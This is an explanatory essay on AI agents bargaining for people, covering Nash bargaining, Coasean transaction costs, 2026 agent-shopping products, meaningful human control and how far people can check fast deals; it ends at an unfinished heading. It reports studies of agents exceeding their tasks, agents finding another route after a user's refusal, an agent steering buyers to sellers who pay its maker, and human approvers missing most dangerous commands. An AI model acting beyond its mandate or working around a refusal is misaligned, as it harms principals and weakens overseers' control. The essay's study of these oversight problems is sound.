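# Whether people still matter in bargaining when AI agents negotiate faster than they can follow

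## AI agents that bargain for people

An AI agent is a software system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps, such as searching websites, writing messages and sometimes spending money, without a person directing each step. During 2026, AI companies, retailers and card networks have been equipping these agents to shop. An agent that can shop can in principle also haggle by making, answering and accepting offers on a person's behalf. When both sides of a deal use agents, the negotiation may be over before either person has read the first message. It is then hard to say what part those people played, or in what sense they agreed.

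The person or organisation for whom an AI agent bargains is called the principal, a term borrowed from economics. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses it for anyone who deploys an agent, including companies, so a negotiation between two agents has a principal on each side.

### Ana's weekly order

Take Ana, who runs a café and buys coffee beans, milk and paper cups every week. Her agent bargains over the order with the agents of many sellers. Before it starts she gives it a mandate, meaning the instructions and limits that bind it: what to buy, by when, for how much at most, and what it must never agree to. (Some payment systems now use the same word for a signed digital record of what an agent may spend.)

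Suppose that without a deal, Ana would buy the same goods from a wholesaler for $100, including the cost of driving there. That is her fallback. Her reservation price, the worst price at which she still prefers a deal to no deal, is therefore $100. One seller's reservation price is $60, because below that it would do better to keep the goods for another customer. The $40 gap between the two reservation prices is the surplus. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, so both want to agree, but each wants more of the $40.

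In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer to where the price should land. Take each side's gain over its fallback, multiply the two gains, and choose the deal that makes the product largest. At a price p Ana gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60, so the quantity to maximise is

(100 − p) × (p − 60) = 400 − (p − 80)²

The squared term is never negative, so the product peaks at 400 when p is $80, and each side gains $20. At $90 the gains would be $10 and $30, and the product only 300. Nash multiplied the gains because he showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the parties leave no joint gain unclaimed; parties in identical positions gain the same amount; the scale used to measure either party's gain does not affect the result; and removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.

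The $80 is a benchmark, and real hagglers may settle anywhere in the range. A common variant gives the two sides unequal weights to represent unequal skill or patience. If Ana's side has a quarter of the weight, the price is $90. Fallbacks matter at least as much. If a second seller firmly offers the same order at $90, Ana will no longer pay the first one more than that, so the surplus shrinks to $30 and the Nash price falls to $75. Her agent has saved her $5 by finding another seller, however well it haggles. Even a skilled agent can lose her money if a seller's agent finds out she would pay $100, because the seller's agent can then hold out for $99.

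### Transaction costs, and Coase on side effects

Ana could do all of this herself by telephone, but she mostly doesn't because it takes too long. At the Nash price she gains only $20, so if the calls take forty minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour, they use up the whole gain. Her time is a transaction cost, meaning a cost of finding a partner, negotiating a deal or enforcing it. An agent that makes the same enquiries for a few cents makes the haggling worthwhile. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs, but for most everyday deals that is still a forecast.

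In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase used transaction costs to explain why firms and markets are organized as they are. His later and more famous argument concerns externalities, the harms that one person's activity causes to people who have no part in it. Coase argued that if transaction costs were low, a polluter and a neighbour could settle the matter by bargaining, without a regulator.

Suppose the extractor fan in Ana's kitchen keeps the tenant upstairs awake. Running it late is worth $50 an evening to her, and quiet is worth $30 to him. If he has a right to quiet, she can pay him between $30 and $50 ($40 by Nash's rule) to let her run the fan. If she has a right to make the noise, he would have to offer her more than $50 to stop, which he won't. The fan runs in either case, and the law only affects who pays. Now suppose negotiating costs the two of them $25 in time and irritation. A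 deal would gain them at most $20, so they don't negotiate. The law then determines whether the fan runs, because it stays off if he has a right to quiet and runs if she has a right to make the noise.

In practice, negotiating over side effects such as noise and fumes is nearly always too expensive, especially when they affect thousands of people who have never met. This is the standard argument for handling them with general rules, and inexpensive AI agents would weaken it.

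### Krier's delivery truck

Seb Krier, who leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. He imagines that everybody has a personal agent that can compare, negotiate and verify in a split second. The agent would build a model of its user's preferences through long conversation and correction. It would record that you put up with loud music on Saturdays but object to it on Sundays, or that you would share a car if the detour took under ten minutes.

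His best-known example is a delivery truck. You have a child with asthma, so your agent broadcasts a higher price for diesel vehicles that enter your street. The truck's agent reads the price while planning its route and works out whether paying you and your neighbours a "clean air fee" is cheaper than going another way. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest road to the hospital, the other agents drop their prices to zero or below to clear a path. Automated escrow holds the money, reputation systems lower the ratings of those who cheat, and a court enforces the fee if the delivery company still refuses to pay.

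To use invented numbers, suppose the detour would cost the company $3 and thirty households together ask for $2. The company pays to send its truck through, and each household receives about seven cents. No one would read a contract over seven cents, and if two hundred trucks a day use the street, each household enters two hundred of these contracts daily. Krier accepts this; he describes agents "managing a million micro-transactions in the background". Residents take part earlier, by shaping the agent, and indirectly, by choosing a provider and voting on the rules, but nothing in the scheme has them approve individual trades.

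Krier deals with several obvious objections, including the holdout problem. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, the last to agree can demand an exorbitant price. Krier would have the owners form a bargaining club in which each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. He says that inflating your figure only risks losing the deal, but on the plainest reading of the scheme, it can also raise your payout. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, a common price that satisfies all of them has to be at least $30,000. The third owner can then claim $40,000 and get it, provided the developer can afford to pay everyone that much. Krier also proposes a recurring fee proportional to the price you claim, which would penalize this owner but would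 also charge people who name a high price honestly.

Another objection is that bargaining depends on who starts with which right. In the fan example, the law determines whether the tenant ends up $40 richer, and that difference can affect the bargain itself. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash this month. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier concedes both points. He calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice, would leave it to existing law and democratic politics, and suggests publicly funded basic agents for people who cannot afford one. He would also leave to the state things that should not have a price, such as the release of a pathogen.

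### The economists' version

Shahidi and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Boston University, one of whom works for Amazon, discuss some of the same developments but are less confident about the outcome. The "singularity" of their title is the collapse in transaction costs. Software may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side performs, all at very low cost. They expect people to adopt agents for the same reasons they now hire brokers, starting in markets where brokers already work, such as property and job search. They also expect agents to take on tasks that nobody bothered with before.

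They point out that classic models of haggling assume people are impatient because their time and attention are scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can open talks months ahead, run many of them at once and stay in them far longer than a person would. They give the example of an agent that begins negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. Ana's agent can negotiate with forty sellers where she would have managed two, which gives her a better fallback in each negotiation, though the sellers' agents can do the same with forty cafés.

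All this depends on the agent understanding fairly well what Ana wants. According to the economists, a principal may be unable to state her preferences fully, because nobody can list every case in advance, or the agent may misread what she does state. For example, if Ana forgets to mention that the milk has to come before she opens at seven, her agent might get her $6 off for delivery at noon. These problems grow with the number of things a principal cares about. A home seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about schools, light, commuting and a dozen other things, and small errors in reporting those preferences can compound. An agent must therefore learn when to act alone and when to go back and ask. The paper calls this "meta-rationality" and treats it as a central design problem, but offers no solution.

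Agents can also harm people other than those they represent. When a tailored job application takes no effort to send, each applicant benefits from sending more, and employers receive more than they can sort. Firms that face shrewder buyers may make their prices harder to compare, and may use the preferences that agents reveal to charge each customer a different price. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question and warn that agents might only move money from one party to another.

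The economists differ most clearly from Krier on who controls the agent. He relies on competition, arguing that users will abandon agents that serve somebody else as the cost of switching falls towards zero. The economists distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and carries from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform hosting the deal lends to its customers, as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and well suited to its site, but it may steer the customer towards whatever pays the platform. A platform can also shut out the agents that customers bring. In an interview with LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi said that either arrangement is technically feasible, and that the choices companies and regulators are making now will be hard to reverse.

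### What agents may buy in late 2026

Some companies have already begun to shut out shoppers' agents. In March 2026, LaMontagne reports, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, which had complained of unauthorised access. Perez reports in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that Amazon is the largest retailer to ban outside agents and wants its customers to use its own agent, Alexa. The airlines Delta and United also bar purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). These bans count against Krier's picture of frictionless switching, at least for now, because being free to change agents is of limited use to a shopper if the shop admits only its own agent.

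When agents are allowed to buy, the principal must usually approve each deal before it becomes binding. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, says that every purchase requires a security check. The service succeeds Instant Checkout, which OpenAI retired in March. Fortune (2026) attributed that failure to errors and to a fee that kept merchants away. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how the new service works. The user adds a card once, and the agent finds the goods. The user then sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment only after this approval, which also leaves a record of what the user authorised. The service is open to a limited group of subscribers in the United States. Meta's agent Muse, which has over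 10 million users according to Perez, also requires approval each time.

CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* describes "Agent Profiles", announced on 21 October, which let a customer authorise a particular agent, watch its purchases separately and revoke its access. According to Medianews, in *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), the customer approves each purchase by default but can instead let the agent spend up to a limit. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples, and may ask for further approval even within the limit. Such a limit is a small case of advance consent, in which the principal agrees through a mandate to deals they have not yet seen. PayBox, a wallet that the payments company MoonPay launched in July for agents running on Claude or ChatGPT, has looser controls. According to Fortune (2026), the user puts money in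 the wallet and tells the agent in plain English what to buy, and a cap or a notice before each purchase is optional.

OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance by spending limit, product category or time period, though the first release doesn't include these options, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

It is doubtful that people want this. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity-software company Okta in which 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, and 41% said they would not do so at all. Early adopters were much more willing, at 62%, so the reluctance may fade with use. For now, it has practical grounds. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping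 trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Shahidi and colleagues predicted these failures, which occurred here with goods far simpler than a house. Volumes are also small. Wahba cites a Bain analysis that attributes under 1% of retailers' web traffic to AI assistants.

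These agents hardly bargain. Merchants keep control of their prices under ChatGPT Wallet, so the agent finds a posted price and the user accepts or declines it. The consumer agents launched in 2026 also all act for buyers. Agents that haggle for private individuals on both sides of a sale are mostly limited to trials, such as Project Deal at the AI company Anthropic. Approving each deal is easy when an agent proposes one television a month, but Krier's street, with two hundred contracts a day, would need a different arrangement.

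### Two things to ask about Ana

Overnight, while Ana slept, her agent exchanged four hundred messages with forty sellers' agents and committed her to a $74 order. The first question is whether her wants, her limits and her power to walk away shaped that price, or whether it would have been much the same for anyone else. The second is how consent and oversight could survive at this pace. That means asking what Ana did beforehand that counts as agreeing to this order, and whether she can still check, stop or undo it before delivery. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. An agent might serve Ana's wishes very well under a mandate she accepted without reading, or she might approve every order with her fingerprint and have no influence on the terms.

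## What it means for a person to be relevant to a deal

Ana slept through the negotiation that committed her to a $74 order, so she approved nothing that night. The order may still depend heavily on her. It supplies her café and uses her money, and her agent negotiated it within limits she wrote. A person can take part in a deal in several ways, and losing one need not mean losing the rest.

### Six roles

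The roles are easiest to see when different people fill them. Suppose Ana sets up a second agent to buy groceries for her father. The agent serves his preferences, so it avoids fish and buys the one brand of tea he likes. Ana writes the mandate, and her brother is the approver, who accepts or rejects each order before it is placed. The money comes from their father's pension, and he can still use the corner shop if the agent finds nothing acceptable, so the rights and the fallback at stake in the bargaining are his. Legislators and the platform that hosts the negotiation make the rules of the market, such as whether a buyer can return spoiled food. The beneficiary is whoever ends up better off, which is mostly the father but on Sundays also includes his grandchildren, who were not consulted.

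In the café order, Ana fills four of these roles. Nobody acted as approver that night, and as a voter she has a very small share in making the rules.

Faster bargaining threatens approval more than any other role, because a person has to approve the terms after the agents find them and before they bind. Every extra deal needs another approval, and the negotiation waits while someone reads. The other roles don't delay the agents. Ana can write one mandate for a year of orders. Her savings and the option of buying from the wholesaler across town support every offer without her doing anything. Legislators take years to change the law of sale, and the café gets its milk in the morning however quickly the agents settle the price. Ana could still lose her other roles, for instance by copying a mandate from a template without reading it, but faster bargaining would not be the cause.

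*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what the user does while the agent works. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything. At successive levels, the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the agent does. Ana is asleep, so she barely counts as an observer. The scale measures involvement during the task, which is what a designer needs to know, but it leaves out most of what Ana contributed.

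Feng et al. also treat the level of autonomy as a decision that developers make. A very capable agent can still stop and ask for approval, so its speed excludes the human approver only if somebody lets it continue without asking. They are wary of relying on approval, though, because a disengaged user may approve without looking. An agent that needs only a quick yes to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs no permission.

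### Would a different wish have changed the deal?

Someone can have a formal role in a deal without affecting it. To check, one can ask a counterfactual question: would the deal have been different if the principal had wanted something else, but the sellers, their costs and the market's rules had stayed the same? If Ana's agent would have bought dairy milk even if she had wanted oat milk, her preferences had no effect on that line of the order.

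If a client signs whatever her lawyer puts in front of her, her signature fails the test, because she would have signed different papers just as readily. The papers may still pass if the lawyer drafted them after an hour of questions about what she wanted, because different answers would have produced different papers. In that case, her influence came entirely through her instructions. If the lawyer printed out a standard form, the client had no influence, even though her signature would look the same.

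Suppose a trustee manages money for a young woman and never consults her. If she had preferred a sports car to a pension, he would have bought the same investments. If she had needed medical treatment, he would have sold some of them to pay for it. His deals depend on her interests but not on her wishes. She is a beneficiary and in some sense owns what he trades, but she is not an author of the deals.

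The third case is an agent that ignores its principal and happens to reach the deal she wanted. Perhaps it buys every café the usual order for its size. Ana gets the beans she likes at a good price, but she would have got the same beans if she hated them. The political scientist Peter Enns argued that middle-income Americans don't revolt against the greater influence of the rich because policy typically matches what they themselves want. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that a similar coincidence is not enough. The counterfactual test supports Gilens's view, since a person whose wishes have no effect gets what she wants only as long as the influential want it too.

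In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had twelve people in the UK help design AI agents to stand in for them on questions about household energy. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, tried the agent out and refined it. In a final survey, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. The survey also asked them about new scenarios, which Fell put to the agents separately. People and agents agreed most where nearly all the people gave the same answer, which is where the personal descriptions mattered least, and agreed less where opinion was split. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power is short. Whenever an agent and its human took opposite sides on this, the agent supported the proposal and the human opposed it. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, but none of them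 could have spotted the pattern, because each saw only their own agent.

The last case is a veto that nobody uses. Say Ana has an hour to cancel each order and has never cancelled one. Her veto can still pass the test, because she would have cancelled if the agent had bought something she disliked, and a seller who expects that will avoid offering it. This holds only if she would have noticed in time. If the notices go to an inbox she never opens, the orders would have gone through whatever she wanted. The record shows no cancellations in either case. A veto is also a limited form of influence, because it can stop a bad deal but cannot by itself produce a better one.

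### Where the test goes wrong

A person's wants can change a deal to her disadvantage. Nash's rule put Ana's price at $80 when she would have paid up to $100. If she had needed the order badly enough to pay $120, the price would have been $90. So the test has to be whether the deal would have moved towards what she wanted, not just whether it would have changed.

The test can also miss real influence. If Ana's mandate and the law both rule out suppliers who use child labour, removing her instruction would not change the order, but it would be odd to conclude that the instruction had no influence. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each of the two causes is enough for the result. Price raises a related difficulty. If forty sellers compete hard, every café may pay $74. Ana's wishes then affect what she buys and hardly affect the price, but that doesn't mean her agent is disloyal.

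A harder problem is that the test takes her wants as given, though the agent may have helped form them. Several of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their minds. One had supported making a discounted tariff for poorer households vary by time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting in front of the television. After the agent pointed out that those households might struggle to change when they use power, the participant said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Perhaps this was ordinary persuasion. Fell points out that people rarely have settled views on such unfamiliar questions, so there may be no fixed opinion to compare with the agent's answer. But if her wants changed to match the agent's answer, a test that varies her wants will not reveal it.

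A deal can leave a person badly placed even if it responds properly to wants she formed on her own. Imagine a system that watches Ana so closely that it always buys exactly what she would have chosen. If she had wanted something else, it would have bought that instead. But it explains nothing and has no off-switch, and nobody takes her calls. She does not understand what the system does in her name, so she could not tell if it began to misread her. She also cannot withdraw, so she depends on the goodwill of whoever runs it. And when it does make a mistake, as any such system will, she has no one to hold to account.

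### Tracking and tracing

A theory first developed for weapons addresses some of these gaps. Campaigners and diplomats debating robots that select and attack targets unaided took up the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that humans should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many states liked the phrase, but nobody had a detailed account of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions. The term has since spread to many other kinds of system (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*).

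They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which uses the same kind of "if it had been otherwise" statement as the test above. Their example is a viewer who sees Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. When she comes back, he is serving for the match, and she switches off the TV. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year's match too. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

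Software can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The agent that buys Ana whatever similar cafés buy has the same fault, and it will buy the wrong thing when she wants something unusual.

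The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A drunk driver is in no state to make good decisions when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. With machines, tracing can fail. A weapon's programmers may know its limits well but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because neither group meets both requirements.

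Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, since a person whose job is to press a button when a light comes on has no real choice. They also argue that control can be exercised at a distance in time and space. Aircraft carry systems that steer them apart when they are about to collide. Because such emergencies last only a split second, pilots defer to these systems by default, though they can override them. The pilot's main duty is to check before flying, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from doing so, he is responsible, but the designers or mechanics may be if they failed him. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

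Ana is in much the same position as that pilot. Her order meets the tracking condition if the agent would have responded to what she cares about, such as getting milk before seven, and to facts such as a seller's record of late deliveries. The tracing condition depends on what she and the agent's supplier knew. Suppose Ana accepts responsibility for the purchase but believes the agent compares every seller, when it compares only those that pay its supplier a commission. The supplier's engineers know this but regard purchases as the customer's responsibility. Then nobody both understands how the agent chooses and accepts responsibility for what it buys, which is the same gap as with the weapon.

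The theory doesn't guarantee that Ana is the person in control. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and whose reasons are relevant is a separate moral question. An agent that reliably steers her towards sellers who pay its maker might count as under meaningful human control, because it does what its maker intends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system for bad ends. Saying what the agent owes Ana in particular requires a theory of representation.

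### Acting for someone who is absent

The classic modern account of representation is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing as making someone "present again". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four views of it. The formalistic view concerns how a representative gets authority and how the represented can punish or remove it. The symbolic view concerns whether people accept the representative as standing for them. The descriptive view concerns how much the representative resembles them, and the substantive view concerns what the representative does on their behalf.

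An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ana's agent has formal authority because she gave it a mandate and can delete it, but that doesn't show whether it buys well. Fell's participants readily accepted their agents, which is roughly what symbolic representation requires, but the agents' answers often differed from their own.

Political theorists also disagree over how far a representative should follow instructions. A delegate does what constituents say they want, while a trustee does what he judges best. Edmund Burke thought a member of Parliament should act as a trustee for the whole nation, not just for the town that elected him. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) raises the same issue for AI systems that decide or recommend on people's behalf.

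Suppose Ana's agent can buy at $80 now or hold out for $70, with one chance in four that the talks fail and she pays the wholesaler $100. Compared with the wholesaler's price, holding out saves her $22.50 on average (three-quarters of $30), while buying now saves her a certain $20. An agent that maximises the average saving will hold out, but Ana is cautious and would rather have the certain $20. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that an agent that acts in a person's place, as an attorney or personal assistant does, has a special duty to act as that person would, and that one with a very different attitude to risk represents them badly. Doctors and travel agents have no such duty, because they don't stand in for the client.

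But the agent's duty must include more than copying its principal. If Ana always takes the first offer, an agent that did the same would be no use to her.

Pitkin took a position between the delegate and trustee views. She wanted representatives to be free to use their judgement, and the people they represent to keep the power to authorise them and call them to account. A representative who goes against people's wishes should be judged by the reasons given. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, describes this middle position as acting in people's interest while responding to their wishes, neither as an independent expert nor as a mere errand-runner. If Ana's agent turns down a $70 offer because the seller often delivers late, it should be able to tell her so in a sentence, rather than hand her a log of four hundred messages, and she should be able to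 overrule it next time. The young woman with the silent trustee is poorly represented by this standard, however well her investments do, because the trustee gives her no reasons that she could respond to.

Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify people's real interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This gap matters more for software than for politicians. An agent with permission to override Ana for her own good would need a way to identify her real interests, and the company that supplies the agent has interests of its own.

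### Who owns the quiet

Even a perfect agent can bargain only with the rights its principal holds. In Krier's example, the delivery company pays the residents for clean air, which assumes that they have a right to clean air and can sell it.

Suppose a truck wakes a street at night. A detour would cost the company $60 a night, each of thirty households would put up with the noise for $1, or $30 in all, and bargaining costs nothing. If the residents own the right to quiet, the company buys it from them for $45 under Nash's rule, or $1.50 per household. If the company owns the right to make noise, the residents can't raise $60 for the detour, so the company pays nothing. As with Ana's fan, only the payment changes. The truck drives through either way, but over 300 nights the payment comes to $450 a household. The right matters because it sets the fallback, which is whether the truck wakes the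 residents when talks fail.

The truck takes the same route in both cases only because the households put the same value on quiet whether they are selling it or buying it, and often people don't. Suppose the households are poor. Each would want $3 a night to give up sleep they are entitled to, which makes $90, but none can spare more than $1 to buy it. If they own the quiet, the company's $60 is too little and the truck takes the detour. If the company owns the noise, the households can raise only $30, which is too little to pay for the detour, and the truck drives through. The result changes with ownership even though bargaining is free and the people and their tastes are the same. Economists call this a wealth effect. Both results are efficient in the usual sense that no further trade would leave both sides better off, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

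Krier concedes this effect but leaves open whether an agent should correct or reproduce people's habit of asking more for what they already own. This is again the choice between trustee and delegate. Some of his other examples also depend on rights. A billionaire who wants a public beach for a party has to make an offer to everyone he would shut out, because they already have a right to be there. Ten thousand residents can name a price for a factory's extra emissions only if the factory needs their consent. Without that right, their agents would be collecting money to pay the factory to stop.

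Krier calls the starting allocation a "normative, collective choice" that agents can only make explicit and easier to contest and renegotiate. He would also take some questions out of the market. Willingness to pay would settle delivery routes, while each person would have an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. That would reduce the advantage of the rich, but somebody must first decide which questions go to a vote. Whether a truck may wake a street at night could plausibly be left to the market or put to a vote. The residents have a say in that decision as citizens, but their agents can't bargain over it in the market, because the bargaining starts from the rights the decision gives the residents.

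## How much of a fast negotiation a person can check

Under per-deal approval, the principal must approve each deal before it is final, so she judges finished terms and doesn't have to foresee every case. But she needs enough time to answer before each offer lapses, enough hours in the day to answer every offer, and enough understanding to tell a good deal from a bad one. Fast bargaining can make any one of these impossible on its own, and solving one problem may not help with another.

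### Latency, volume and comprehension

Latency is the delay before a person can react. Suppose a power company's agent offers Ana cheap electricity for the next hour, in an offer that lapses after two seconds. The terms are simple and she gets only one such offer a day, but she can't take out her phone in two seconds. A human assistant would also be too slow. She could ask for offers to stay open longer, though a seller may charge for the wait. She could let the deal close and keep a veto window, a fixed time in which she can cancel it. Or she could tell the agent beforehand what to accept.

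Volume is a separate problem from speed. Suppose every offer stays open until evening, but Ana gets more offers each day than she can read. Keeping them open longer doesn't help, because just as many arrive the next day. She needs more readers or a way to choose which offers to read.

A person can fail to understand the effects of a single contract even with a week to study it. Suppose Ana's agent proposes leasing a coffee machine at a good price, on condition that she use only the lessor's beans. Last month the agent signed a contract to buy at least 20 kilos of beans a month from another roaster. Either deal is reasonable alone, but together they make her pay for beans she can't use, and she couldn't discover this from the lease itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new difficulty with approving agents' actions: the information needed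 to judge an action may lie outside it. More time helps Ana only if she knows where to look. It would help more if the agent showed her each new deal alongside the ones it affects, or avoided terms that interact.

The remedies can also interfere with each other. If Ana spends five minutes understanding a deal instead of thirty seconds glancing at it, she gets through a tenth as many. A day-long veto window gives her time to react, but it always leaves a full day's deals waiting for her.

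### Twelve hundred deals a day

Suppose Ana's café has grown into a small chain, and her agent negotiates nearly everything it buys, including ingredients, delivery slots, advertisements and electricity by the minute. The agent closes 1,200 deals a day. If Ana spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would need ten hours a day. At her rate of $30 an hour, that would cost $300 a day, or 25 cents a deal. Many of the deals are worth less than that, and approving each one would bring back the transaction cost the agent was meant to remove.

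Now suppose that 12 of the 1,200 are bad, and that Ana recognises a bad deal whenever she reads one. She decides to read 60 a day, picked at random, which takes half an hour. Each bad deal has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that she finds at least one is about

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

or 46%. To raise it to 95% she would have to read about 265 deals, which takes more than two hours. Finding one also leaves the rest in place. On average her sample of 60 contains 0.6 of a bad deal, and the other 11.4 go through unread.

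The odds improve over a week. If the same fault in the agent produces a dozen bad deals every day, five daily samples give Ana about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and she can then correct her instructions. Random checks are therefore a fair way to find a persistent fault, though they are unlikely to stop any particular deal.

She could instead read only the deals above a certain price. Reading a deal costs her 25 cents and one deal in a hundred is bad, so a check is worth making only if a bad deal would lose her more than $25. Suppose sixty deals a day are above $25 and total $3,000, while the other 1,140 total $570. Reading the sixty takes half an hour, the same as the random sample, and if bad deals are equally common at every size, it gives her the same 46% chance of finding at least one. But the sixty deals account for 84% of the money, so if every bad deal wastes the same share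 of its price, she catches 84% of the waste on average, compared with 5% from the random sample.

A seller's agent that works out the threshold can avoid review by splitting a $60 order into three of $20. Losses can also build up below the threshold without anyone cheating. If Ana's agent overpays by five cents on each of the 1,140 small deals, she loses $57 a day, or nearly $21,000 a year, and no single deal would look wrong to her even if she read it. She would notice the loss in the totals, for instance by comparing a month's electricity costs with the ordinary tariff. A deal's price can also understate its harm, as when a 20-cent deal gives a seller the names of her customers. Ana would probably do best to read every large deal and every deal that involves sensitive information, read a sample of the rest, and check the totals once a week.

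### What repeated approval does to attention

Those sums rest on the optimistic assumption that Ana recognises every bad deal she reads. People tend to go along with what an automated system proposes instead of looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which someone who answers too many prompts stops reading them, even if she distrusts the system that sends them.

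Both have a precedent in older software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier research which found that few people pay attention to or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people tend to accept a consent box if it resembles familiar boilerplate. Most of the new evidence comes from programming, where an agent asks permission before it runs commands on someone's computer. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If Ana says yes five hundred times without reading, an agent that learns her wishes from her answers may treat every yes as evidence of what she wants, even though it has learned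 little about that.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports belong to both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt for Ana to accept a seller's standard terms would have the same defect.

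The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

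The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been laxer. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which it made the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. Even so, the testers caught very few dangerous commands. Fatigue can't fully explain this, since they missed about five in six at the start.

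These figures come from computer commands, not purchases, but they suggest how inattention would affect Ana's results. If she recognised 13.6% of bad deals, reading all 1,200 would catch 1.6 of the 12 on average and take ten hours. At the late-session rate of 5%, she would catch 0.6, the same as an attentive reader would catch in half an hour with a random sample. Her break-even point would also rise. At 13.6%, a 25-cent check would be worth its cost only if a bad deal would lose her more than about $184.

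Letting people write their own rules for when the agent must ask does not necessarily solve this. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 such rules. Of these, 26 settled a decision in advance and 114 required the agent to ask. Under these rules, the agents took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

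A refusal can also achieve less than the person expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that when a user denies permission, agents by design look for another way to finish the task. This is what Ana wants if she turns down an order of paper cups because the price is too high, since her agent can try another seller. But if she has decided to stop using paper cups, the agent could still order them elsewhere without violating her refusal, even though she no longer wants them.

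### From steps to plans

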